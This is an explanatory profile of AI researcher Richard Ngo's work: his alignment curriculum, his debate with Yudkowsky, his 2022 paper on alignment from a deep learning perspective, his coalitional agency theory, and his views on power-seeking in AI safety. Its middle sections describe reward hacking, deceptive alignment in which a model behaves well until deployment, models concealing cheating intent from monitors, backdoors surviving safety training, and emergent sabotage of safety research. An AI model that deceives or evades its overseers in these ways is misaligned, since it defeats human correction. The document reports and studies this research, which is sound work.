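# Richard Ngo on X: threads on alignment, coalitional agency and the politics of AI safety

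## From the alignment course to the resignation from OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who writes about how to keep advanced AI under human direction, and about the politics of the people who work on that problem. The Foresight Institute's biography, *Richard Ngo*, lists a degree in philosophy and computer science at Oxford, graduate study at Cambridge, and a first safety job as a research engineer at Google DeepMind. In 2021 Ngo joined OpenAI's governance team, where the work was forecasting what advanced AI could do and what risks it carried, according to the show notes for Hsu's podcast interview *Dreamers and Doomers*. Ngo left in November 2024 and has worked independently since, mostly on a theory of minds as coalitions of smaller agents. Ngo's collection of 22 science fiction stories, *The Gentle Romance*, came out in December 2025.

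The X account, @RichardMCNgo, had about 85,000 followers in June 2026. Many of its posts read as short essays of several paragraphs, and Ngo has reworked some threads into essays elsewhere. A machine classification of 198 recent posts put 29% under alignment research, 11.8% under elites, 8.5% under globalism and 6.9% under national conservatism. These figures are rough because a program did the sorting and one long post can touch all four subjects. The percentages also do not correspond to whole numbers of posts. They show little more than that someone who follows Ngo for alignment research will also get a good deal of politics.

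Most of what Ngo wrote between 2020 and 2024 concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Alignment is the problem of making such systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train a neural network rather than writing its behavior by hand. The usual method in those years was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a model to predict text. People then rate its answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the second rates highly. Ngo's early worry starts with that last step, because training rewards whatever earns a good rating, which can differ from what the raters wanted.

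### The alignment course

In 2020 Ngo wrote *AGI safety from first principles*, a long explanation of why advanced AI might escape human control. It soon became a set text in a course Ngo designed. Before the course, newcomers had to piece the field together from blog posts and conversations with researchers. The course came out of a Cambridge effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation, and it supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. Dewi Erwan ran the program and Ngo chose the readings. In *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo (2021) reported about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest cohort. Participants read for eight weeks, met weekly in groups of four to six, and finished with a project.

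The course was organized as an argument. After an optional primer on machine learning, the first week covered the case for expecting AGI, including a forecast that training networks the size of a human brain for high-impact tasks would probably become feasible within four decades. The second week, on goals, distinguished *outer* alignment (writing a reward that captures what the designers want) from *inner* alignment (getting the trained system to adopt that aim rather than another that also scored well). It also introduced instrumental convergence, the thesis that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to survive and acquire resources. After a week on how catastrophe might follow, the course turned to technical proposals, first learning from human demonstrations and ratings, then breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check. The last two weeks of reading covered interpretability,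 which studies what happens inside a network, mathematical theories of agents, and governance.

A participant from an earlier round pointed out that the required readings for the second week now assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had learned only from Ngo's 2020 text that goals were not logically necessary. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and swapped in a reading by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that addressed it. Much of Ngo's later work returns to what it means to have a goal.

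Ngo kept maintaining the curriculum while at OpenAI. In a later version, he gave interpretability its own week and grouped agent theory with governance and careers. The people who had been running the course founded a separate organization, BlueDot Impact, to concentrate on teaching, in August 2022 according to co-founder Jamie Bernardi's account in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*. It now runs courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives a total of more than 10,000 people trained by 2026, but this covers all its courses and doesn't show how many people worked through Ngo's syllabus.

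### The debate with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Ngo debated AI alignment over several days on Discord with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for his pessimism about averting an AI catastrophe. They began with Ngo's suggestion that AIs would at some point do most of the alignment work themselves. Ngo thought it plausible that developers could build systems that were far better than people at understanding the world, or at proving theorems, but much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Evolution had shaped humans to survive and compete, he argued, and training need not do the same to AIs. Yudkowsky replied that the two abilities have too much in common for developers to separate them so easily, just as nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without it also learning to drive blue ones. They disagreed about whether an AI strong enough to make a real difference to alignment research would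 already be dangerous. Rohin Shah, summarizing the exchange for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), shared Ngo's optimism on several points and wished the two had spent longer on that last question.

Ngo ended the discussion with a higher overall estimate of risk, although Yudkowsky's arguments about goal-directed planning had been less persuasive than expected. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* presents Ngo's written case with Yudkowsky's comments. Ngo expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into COVID, and concluded that the interventions under discussion needed more than that. Ngo also predicted that AIs would surpass people at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of science while remaining far from fully general. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends."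 Both therefore allowed for AI that excels at mathematics well before any catastrophe, so success in mathematics cannot settle their other disagreements.

### The 2022 paper

Ngo's next large piece restated the worry in terms familiar to people who train neural networks. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) complained that earlier writing either relied on abstract concepts from older AI or discussed deep learning very informally, and they counted Ngo's own 2020 text as informal. They assumed that a developer pretrains a large model, fine-tunes it with RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks, and then deploys it without further training. The *policy* is the resulting network, viewed as something that chooses actions.

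The chain begins with reward hacking, or earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward works. In one early experiment, human raters tried to teach a claw to grasp a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. A policy trained to make money on the stock market might likewise learn that manipulating the market makes the most money.

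Careful supervisors could catch much of this, but the job gets harder once a policy has *situational awareness*, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing actions. That knowledge might include the fact that it is a machine learning system, or which behavior its supervisors are looking for. Such a policy could behave well wherever it predicts detection and exploit the flaw everywhere else. Each penalty then teaches the policy which misbehavior people notice, and supervisors cannot easily tell whether it has stopped misbehaving or become harder to catch. In a later revision, Ngo and colleagues reported that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own architecture and training. This is evidence that the model had such knowledge but, as they acknowledge, weaker evidence that a model would use it unprompted.

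The argument then moves from behavior to goals. In one example, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting keys always helped. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys it didn't need. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Improving such an agent's planning could make the problem worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

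Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having an internal goal if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. They argue that planning is useful enough for future networks to acquire such goals, without insisting that the networks of the time had them. They also expect the goals to generalize beyond the situations seen in training. For example, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French, apparently because it had learned something like general obedience.

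The paper's rule of thumb is that training favors whatever goals correlate most consistently with reward, and these may be bad ones. If raters hold false beliefs, being convincing correlates with reward better than being truthful. The goal of increasing the recorded reward number correlates with reward perfectly. Acquiring resources helps with so many tasks that training might reinforce it as a goal in itself. A policy may well learn decent goals too, and Ngo and colleagues grant that with luck these could prevent serious harm, but they worry about loopholes. For example, a policy might value both honesty and making money, and be able to search through a great many ways of making money. If its notion of honesty is slightly off, the search will tend to find schemes that the policy considers honest but we would not.

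Power-seeking comes last. The paper borrows a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation *s* as its average value across many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = average over *R* of V_*R*(*s*)

where V_*R*(*s*) is how well an agent can do from *s* if it is after *R*. For reward functions drawn at random, the best policies tend to head for situations with high power. Training does not draw goals at random, though, so the theorem's bearing on a real network depends on the preceding step, about which goals training favors.

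The most important part of the paper is a small model of deception. In it, training rewards action A, but the policy's internal goal favors action B. A policy that optimizes only for the present moment takes B and scores badly, so training changes it until it takes A. A policy that plans far ahead takes A from the start, because a high score protects its goal from modification and makes people more likely to trust and deploy it. By the end of training, supervisors see A in both cases, but the policy that plans ahead takes B after deployment.

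For this to happen, the policy has to detect when training is over. GPT-4 showed a related but different skill when it perfectly sorted news articles by whether they could have been in its pretraining data. The revised paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well in one calendar year and badly in another. In the largest models, the bad behavior often survived safety training. This supports the claim that deception can persist once present, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

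Ngo and colleagues published the work as a position paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. The first version predates ChatGPT, and developers now also reward models for passing checks that a computer can run, such as a program's tests. Two results from 2025 bear on the argument. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down, which is very close to what Ngo and colleagues predicted in 2022. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where those cheats worked.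 As it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research code and reason deceptively about its goals, though the training had rewarded neither. This links reward hacking to wider misalignment, in a setting the researchers had designed to make cheating likely. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misalignment, a remedy that was not in the 2022 paper.

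### AGI by the clock

The 2022 paper had treated AGI as a threshold that a system either reaches or does not. In spring 2023, Ngo proposed a scale instead, in two Twitter threads that became the post *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023). He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t* per task.

| Time *t* | Tasks on which the system must beat experts |
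|---|---|
| 1 second | trivia, recognizing objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | questions about a short text, looking up facts, simple photo edits |
| 1 hour | exams, short articles, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| 1 day | insightful essays, business deals, new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | founding a startup, large software projects, novel scientific discoveries |
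| 1 year | nearly everything |

The time limit applies only to the human. Ngo extended the scale to groups with a second number: a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Ngo judged the systems of early 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to becoming 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming 1-hour AGIs. Ngo used time as the measure because both people and language models find it hard to stay coherent over long periods, and because long tasks cost more to train on.

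One commenter doubted that task length was the right measure. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and working out the design principles of a strange new laser sensor might each take a person a month. The commenter thought AI might soon be able to do the first, but that language models would need new algorithms to do the second, because it requires developing concepts that appear nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would not become capable of all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than someone without the framework would guess.

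The post also listed things that neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025. Some of these predictions are too vague to score, such as "human-level situational awareness", which has no agreed test, but others can be scored.

Ngo correctly forecast that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps on its own, apart from the most complex ones. By late 2025, coding agents were building and publishing simple apps from a written description. He also forecast coherent five-minute films, which did not arrive on time. He had cut that forecast from twenty minutes, but the leading video generators at the end of 2025 still made clips of well under a minute, which people had to stitch together. He was right that the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. At the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the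 best model it had measured could complete software tasks that take humans about five hours, with a 50% success rate.

Events after the deadline fit Ngo's framework better than they fit the pace Ngo predicted. When pressed in the comments, Ngo guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherence over several days six or seven years away, around 2029 or 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, then also at OpenAI, expected growth to start slowly and accelerate as AI got better at AI research. Kokotajlo thought that by the end of 2027 AI would at least match humans at nearly everything Ngo had listed as things humans would still do better. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is only one part of the "most cognitive tasks" in the definition, so the definition sets a higher bar, but on this evidence Kokotajlo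 was closer.

### Leaving OpenAI

On 13 November 2024 Ngo resigned and posted the farewell message to colleagues on X. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness and Ngo's boss, had left three weeks before. DatacenterDynamics quotes Ngo as writing that there was "no single main driver" of the decision. Ngo still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which had made it "harder for me to trust" that the work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. Ngo also wrote that the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission to make AGI go well seemed on track, but that Ngo and others had gradually realized how hard it was to contribute to the "go well" part in a robustly positive way, especially in preventing existential risks. Ngo added that the scale of what AGI might bring can amplify people's biases, rationalizations and tribalism.

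Ngo names no events in the sentence about unanswered questions. The twelve months it refers to began within days of the board dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom OpenAI soon reinstated. They also included the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's team on aligning superhuman AI. Leike had said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Ngo's wording is milder and less specific. Ngo describes a loss of trust without accusing anyone, and leaves unclear whether better answers would have changed the decision. By 2026, Ngo openly regretted having deferred to OpenAI. Ngo's tone on leaving was also friendly. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes Ngo as having "really enjoyed" the job, and as asking the colleagues who stayed for clarity about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission." Ngo was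 not immediately looking for another job, and planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and alignment.

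## Coalitional agency: minds as coalitions, 2024 to 2026

The 2022 paper was about which goals training would give a neural network. By 2024 Ngo was asking what happens to those goals as an AI gets smarter and reflects on them. They may become more systematic: an AI that starts with a jumble of aims could find a simpler rule that covers most of them, then a simpler one still, until it wants as much as possible of one simple thing. Ngo calls that end point *squiggle-maximization*, since the thing might be a tiny pattern that nobody else values. The 2024 post *Coalitional agency* explains why an AI might never reach it.

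The explanation starts from instrumental convergence. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it has no reason to bring the goal back, so it should be wary of letting its goals change. But it can't freeze them completely, because goals depend on concepts, and concepts change as the agent learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose top priority is getting their soul into heaven, and who then learns that souls and heaven don't exist. They could keep the old goal only by endlessly working out what would be best if God did exist. It makes more sense to drop the goal or adapt it, say into avoiding torture while alive.

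Ngo models this pull between keeping goals and tidying them as a negotiation. Each goal behaves like a small agent, or *subagent*, that understands its situation and tries to survive. The wish for tidier goals is another party to the negotiation. Outside pressures affect each party's bargaining power and how easily the parties can make binding deals, but they don't dominate. A goal that locked in its influence early can keep it after the rest of the mind has outgrown that goal, much as childhood goals still affect Ngo's behavior. Squiggle-maximization is the special case in which the wish for tidiness has overwhelming bargaining power.

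Ngo admits that all of this is open to doubt. Researchers still disagreed about whether whole AIs had situational awareness, let alone their parts. Developers also adjust a network's goals during training without its consent. Ngo replies that AIs may come to influence their own training by generating the data, choosing what to explore, or persuading the people in charge. Binding deals are harder to explain, because nothing outside the mind enforces them and an agent will be tempted to break promises made by an earlier, more ignorant self. Ngo's tentative answer is that if an agent breaks its past self's commitments, its future self can break the ones it makes now, so many agents might settle on keeping them. Ngo had no proof of this and made finding one a main aim of the research.

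If this picture is right, it gives some hope for alignment. A subagent that sided with people could gain influence over the others just by being able to warn people about them. A much smarter AI might also give up little by honoring the wishes of the people who came before it. Ngo hopes for this but warns against wishful thinking.

### Two theories of agency

In March 2025 Ngo published a longer essay that compared the idea with the two best existing theories of what an agent is. The standard one is expected utility maximization. An agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and goals, in the form of a utility function U that gives each outcome a number. It takes the action *a* with the highest average utility:

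EU(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

This works well for one-off choices from a fixed menu, but Ngo thinks it fits badly when an agent makes a series of choices and learns from them. The theory keeps beliefs and goals entirely separate, but agents build both out of the same concepts, so losing the concept of a soul disrupts the believer's beliefs and goals at once. The theory also doesn't account well for habits that an agent picks up by trial and error before it has any idea why they work.

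Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, starts with how beliefs form. It treats the brain as a stack of layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below, from patches of light at the bottom to dogs and cats at the top. When a prediction clashes with an observation, the brain can either revise the prediction or act to make it come true. Someone whose brain firmly predicts that their hand is around a cup can resolve the mismatch by reaching for the cup. In this theory, goals are beliefs too rigid to revise. One commenter pointed out that this definition also counts many addictions and biases as goals. The theory includes expected utility maximization as a special case. If P(*o*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* in this goal-like sense, then setting U(*o*) = log P(*o*) gives an ordinary utility function, provided we ignore the value of gathering information.

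Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of internal conflict. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, and economists can describe two utility maximizers bargaining, but Ngo knew of no comparable account of two goals bargaining inside one active inference agent. Ngo wants a *scale-free* theory, one that describes parts of a mind, whole minds, companies and countries in the same terms. Active inference isn't scale-free, because it treats agents as cooperative on the inside and strategic on the outside. Ngo proposes replacing it with *coalitional agency*, in which agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, and those subagents consist of smaller ones. Ngo acknowledges that the broad idea goes back to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo's addition is an attempt to reach it from both utility maximization and active inference.

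Agency may not be scale-free. Another commenter argued that evolution strongly favors cooperation among the parts of one body because they live or die together, while members of a community can prosper at each other's expense. That would make the individual a special level. Ngo's case for scale-freeness rests mostly on similarities between minds, companies and countries, which don't rebut this objection.

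### Dividing a cake

The first route to coalitional agency starts from the question of what several utility maximizers would form if they joined together. The usual answer comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under assumptions that look reasonable, the group must itself be a utility maximizer whose utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities.

Ngo thinks this leaves too few options. Suppose that Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, so that a tenth slice is worth as much to them as the first. Let *x* be Alice's share and *w* the weight the merged agent gives her. It then maximizes

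U(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (1 − *w*)·(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)·*x*

If *w* is above 1/2, U rises with *x* and Alice gets the whole cake; if *w* is below 1/2, Bob gets it. At exactly 1/2, U equals 1/2 for every division, so the agent doesn't care who gets what. But if giving cake to Bob lowers U by *c* per cake, U becomes 1/2 − *c*·(1 − *x*), which is highest when Alice gets it all, however small *c* is. No choice of *w* makes the agent strictly prefer an even split. Tossing a coin doesn't fix this, because a utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to the best outcome in it, and whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out.

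A commenter replied that Ngo hadn't taken the word "linear" seriously. Suppose Alice and Bob each bring a sack of flour, and each is equally likely to turn out to be the easier one to bake for. A sack makes 12 cakes for the easier one and 10 for the other, so alone, each expects 11 cakes. If they merge and give everything to whoever is easier, that person gets 24 cakes, so each expects 12. Both gain beforehand, even though one of them will end up with nothing. And if Alice and Bob care less about each extra slice, as people do, a weighted sum can divide the cake sensibly. With equal weights, and square roots in place of *x* and 1 − *x*, the best division is half each.

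Ngo agreed with all this and said the real problems arise when bargaining is "even slightly less idealized". Each side has a reason to lie about how hard it is to provide for. (Ngo writes that they would overstate the difficulty, but under this deal they would gain by understating it.) Whoever learns that no cake is coming has a reason to defect. A friend of Alice's could also divert Bob's resources to her by offering the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. I think the commenter is right about the arithmetic, and the example now supports only a point about trust.

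Another commenter argued that two AIs should want a merger that leaves no way to make one better off without hurting the other, and that only mergers that produce a utility maximizer, sometimes after a coin toss, achieve this. Ngo replied by comparing the merger to a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions and they can't always talk first, some of their choices will clash, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's interests into account, but few people would agree to that because nothing would keep the dictator considerate. Couples therefore accept some inefficiency so that each spouse keeps some power, and democracies do the same.

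Unlike spouses, AIs might be able to jointly build a successor, check its code as they build it, and hand over all their resources to it. Ngo thinks this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, which an uninterpretable neural network lacks. Even then, an agent could claim that going without cake makes it very angry, then rebuild itself to make the claim true. The commenter suggested that AIs might find ways to verifiably reveal their internals to each other. If they can, the case for merging into one maximizer looks much stronger.

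### Markets, auctions and votes

When agents can't guarantee each other's honesty, Ngo expects them to agree on a decision procedure that is *incentive compatible*, meaning that each agent does best by following it. In "I cut, you choose", for example, the person cutting the cake has an incentive to cut it evenly, and nobody has to trust what anyone says about how much they like cake. Other simple procedures put each subagent in charge of one type of decision, or let one subagent choose whom to delegate to. Ngo thinks subagents would bargain over procedures rather than outcomes because they can't list every situation they will face.

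Such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, so it is odd to call it an agent. Ngo's second route is meant to fix this. It starts with an active inference agent and changes how the agent settles disagreements among its subagents. The standard method is to average their views, giving more weight to the more confident ones, which rewards exaggeration. If one subagent puts the chance of rain at 80% and another at 40%, the first can claim 100% to pull the average closer to its real estimate. Ngo proposes a different mechanism for each of three jobs.

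Subagents bet on predictions in a market. A share in "it will rain" pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the price is 0.6, a subagent that believes the probability of rain is 0.8 expects to make 0.2 per share, and its buying pushes the price up. Subagents that predict well grow richer, so their bets move prices more. Subagents can also profit from contradictions, for example when the prices of "rain" and "no rain" don't add up to 1.

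Actions need a different mechanism, because a trader who expects a complex plan to happen can profit by predicting any piece of it, but one who wants it to happen has to coordinate every piece. Ngo therefore proposes that subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect whatever reward it brings, so a bidder who exaggerates the value of a bad plan loses money. A commenter objected that a subagent might still overbid now to mislead its rivals and profit later.

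No outcome can settle a bet about values, so Ngo turns to voting. Ngo favors drawing one ballot at random, a rule Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for moral decisions. A voter with 30% of the votes then gets its favorite option 30% of the time. Two voters who both want to avoid the risk of a random draw can do better by switching to a compromise, and repeated deals form coalitions of coalitions. Ngo points out a weakness in the rule, which is that voters gain by starting from extreme positions and demanding concessions.

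The market's prices serve as the whole agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote serves as its goals. Ngo's *coalitional agency hypothesis* is that the two routes converge, so utility maximizers who bargained ideally over procedures would often choose one like this. Ngo supports this with work by Andrew Critch in which agents who disagree about the future bet their influence on their predictions, and those who predict well end up in charge. Critch's work supports the use of a market but gives no comparable support to the auction or the vote.

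Incentive compatibility may also rule out too few procedures for Ngo's purposes. A commenter cited the *revelation principle* from economics, under which any procedure where people lie strategically can be redesigned to apply each person's best lie for them, so that everyone can be honest and the outcome is the same. By that standard, almost any procedure qualifies. Another commenter worried about safety, because people want a powerful AI to keep its goals when it discovers something new, and that is hard to show for a group of bargaining subagents.

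### Does a mind need subagents?

One objector thought the construction unnecessary, because a single agent could decide to listen to others and behave as their coalition would want without having a coalition inside it. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need companies because individuals could sign contracts with each other. Economists could describe a company that way, but they would find it much harder to follow something like a fight over its HR policy. The objector replied that nobody would define individuals as companies, or say that only companies have agency. I think the objector is right on this point. Ngo's analogy supports treating coalitions as a useful unit of analysis, which is a weaker claim than that agents consist of them.

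A researcher who had heard Ngo speak at a conference at Carnegie Mellon went further and defended AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent with no subagents. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but a rough approximation learned various games from scratch. Basic chess engines also keep beliefs and goals separate, and they work very well. The researcher granted that a complex agent might contain subagents, but expected them to become as specialized as the organisms in a Portuguese man o' war, a colony that people mistake for a single jellyfish. From the outside, such a colony acts like an ordinary agent with one purpose.

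The researcher added that the most successful machine learning systems didn't look like coalitions. One example was *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each input to a few specialized parts of a network and which didn't seem worthwhile to the researcher. Many of the largest models now use this design, which weakens the example. But the design's success gives Ngo's view little support, because developers train the experts together on one objective, so the experts have no separate interests to bargain over.

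Ngo conceded that the division into subagents ends with simple ones that could be described as utility maximizers with a very limited scope. A subagent for picking up a cup might get 1 if it succeeds within a second, 0 if it fails and −10 if it knocks the cup over. Higher-level agents have to form new concepts, and Ngo thinks AIXI stops being a useful guide there. The chess program Stockfish can play moves that go against every human intuition because it has calculated so many lines. In an agent that can't calculate that far, one part needs to be able to object to another's clever plan without understanding it, on the grounds that such plans tend to fail. Forcing all the parts to think in the same terms would remove that ability. Ngo compares it to merging political factions, where the merged party usually drops something one faction cared about.

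Ngo also agreed that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents "converge in the limit of optimality". The disagreement is about how far away that limit is. Ngo thinks AIs would reach it only once they could plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, well past superintelligence. Until then, Ngo expects coalitions to be the better model, even for significantly superhuman AIs. The argument depends on coalitions being more robust, and Ngo admitted that the notion of robustness was still "pre-theoretic". The researcher later began to doubt that Bayesian reasoning, AIXI's foundation, is a complete theory of intelligence, but remained unconvinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

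They also disagreed about whether coalitions last. The researcher thought subagents might pick a leader at random and obey it. Ngo replied that this is very wasteful, and that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. But picking a leader at random isn't always wasteful. In the linear cake example, it gives each side half the cake on average, and no other arrangement gives both sides more. It is wasteful when each extra slice matters less than the last, but then an ordinary weighted sum works too. So this argument also depends on whether the parties can trust whoever ends up in charge.

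### What Ngo and others have proved

The main formal result so far came out of MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with mentors. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a high probability means that the agent both expects the outcome and favors it. They published the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. To combine agents P₁ to Pₙ, they multiply:

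P(*o*) = (1/Z) × P₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(*o*)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities also add up to 1. This method is called *logarithmic pooling*. It suits neural networks because many of them add up scores for each possible output and then turn the scores into probabilities. If several parts of a network contribute to the scores, the output is a logarithmic pool of those parts.

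Agent *i* values an outcome *o* at log P_*i*(*o*), the same quantity that developers maximize when they train a language model to predict text. An agent gains from joining the pool if its average value is higher when outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow the agent's own. Lee and colleagues ask when every member can gain at once.

With two outcomes, the members can never all gain from pooling. An agent gains only if the pool is surer of the agent's favorite than the agent was, and the pool's probability always lies between the members' own, so someone loses. With three or more outcomes, all can gain. Suppose one agent gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 19%, 1% and 80%, and another gives them 1%, 19% and 80%. Pooling these with equal weights gives about 5%, 5% and 90%, and each agent's average value rises from −0.54 to −0.51. The rise in C, which both favor,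 from 80% to about 90% outweighs the rise in each agent's least favorite outcome from 1% to about 5%. Some of this gain is just added certainty, because any agent with a favorite could raise its own average value by becoming more certain of it.

In some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. The same is true of any group that pools by simple averaging, which amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. This is awkward for Ngo's earlier essay, because its voting rule also draws a random winner. The theorem doesn't cover the deals that the essay lets voters strike before the draw, so gains for every member would have to come mostly from those deals.

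Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a chatbot to play a benevolent character strengthens that character's villainous opposite. They prove that, for small changes, deliberately bringing out the villain and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the good character alone. The proof applies to their mathematical model of a chatbot and doesn't establish whether the same is true of a real one.

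The paper leaves out much of what made coalitional agency distinctive. Its coalition members are fixed distributions that don't bid, bargain or lie, so incentive compatibility never comes up. Nobody has yet proved the hypothesis that the two routes meet. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which is separate from Ngo's work, identifies a related gap in game theory, whose models can cover which coalitions will form and what they will achieve, but not whether a coalition counts as a single agent.

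On one of his MATS pages, Ngo asks for fellows to help build the theory and warns that the work will be "highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory". One of the recent projects on another MATS page treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly shared interests, which is close to the 2024 puzzle about keeping old promises. Another project builds on results about *Löbian cooperation*, in which programs cooperate once they can prove that the other will. It extends those results to cases where the programs have only probabilities.

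Ngo has meanwhile recast the theory around the contrast between centralized and distributed agents. In *distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo describes centralized agents as more efficient and distributed ones, whose subagents have more autonomy, as more robust. A coalitional agent would ideally be both. Ngo says that robustness is hard to formalize because it means performing well in situations that nobody predicted. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to decision theory, asked about a group of AIs that all had the same values, which would have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo answered that they might still not *know* they shared values, so each might prefer to keep resources for itself. Ngo thinks they need a shared habit such as honesty, like the one that lets a small-town shop leave out a box for payment. Dai thought ordinary game theory could explain the box, since a thief risks their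 reputation for very little.

Ngo applied the same contrast to politics in a July 2025 post on X, copied by SuperX, which says that the top two political quadrants prefer centralized coordination and the bottom two prefer distributed coordination. He explained his reasoning in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in 2026, arguing that if "the principles of agency are scale-free", then evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. The mathematics so far gives a reason for caution about moving between levels like this. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent can gain from joining a group while some of its own subagents lose.

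## How a movement should handle power: the political threads of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, four months before leaving OpenAI, Ngo published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), which called the AI safety community *structurally power-seeking*. He meant that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, preferring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, recruiting students, and trying to control how AIs get their values.

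Ngo granted that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power, but thought the AI safety community did more of it than most advocacy groups. He argued that people who judge actions by their results will see power as an obvious means to almost any result. Many of them also believe the rest of the world will act too late, so somebody needs a central plan. And the movement draws mostly on elites with similar motives. A commenter asked whether it really sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo said he wasn't sure, and added rapid growth to his reasons. Neither compared the groups in detail.

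### Why control invites backlash

Outsiders can't easily check why a group wants power, because selfish and public-spirited people often take the same steps to get it. Outsiders therefore look at who ends up stronger. Ngo thinks this is sensible, since people often invent arguments for power they already want, but it means good intentions don't protect a group from suspicion. The results he lists include critics attacking the decision to withhold AI models from the public, journalists writing about AI safety as a conspiracy, and an *accelerationist* movement forming around open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

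The backlash can escalate. Someone who thinks it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well has to worry about everyone who might spoil the plan. They try to control those people, who resist, and the resistance makes the situation look more dangerous, which seems to justify more control. Ngo also expected power struggles to get harder to win, because people who are extremely good at them would join as AI became more important.

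Ngo recommended working on legitimacy instead, for example by informing the public or designing ways to stop AI from concentrating power. He also advised backing broadly competent decision-makers even if they don't yet worry about AI, because they probably will as it improves. In a later addition, which he thought might matter most in practice, he told readers to stop trying to guarantee success and to make contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

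Several readers objected that this advice came from an OpenAI employee. One wrote that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety group, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Ngo had written that he left companies out because everyone already knows they seek power. That reason doesn't show how a safety group could restrain a stronger rival without gaining power itself. Another commenter, Will Aldred, suggested that the community get better at winning. Ngo told someone else that the hope of escaping the backlash by being cleverer was mostly an illusion.

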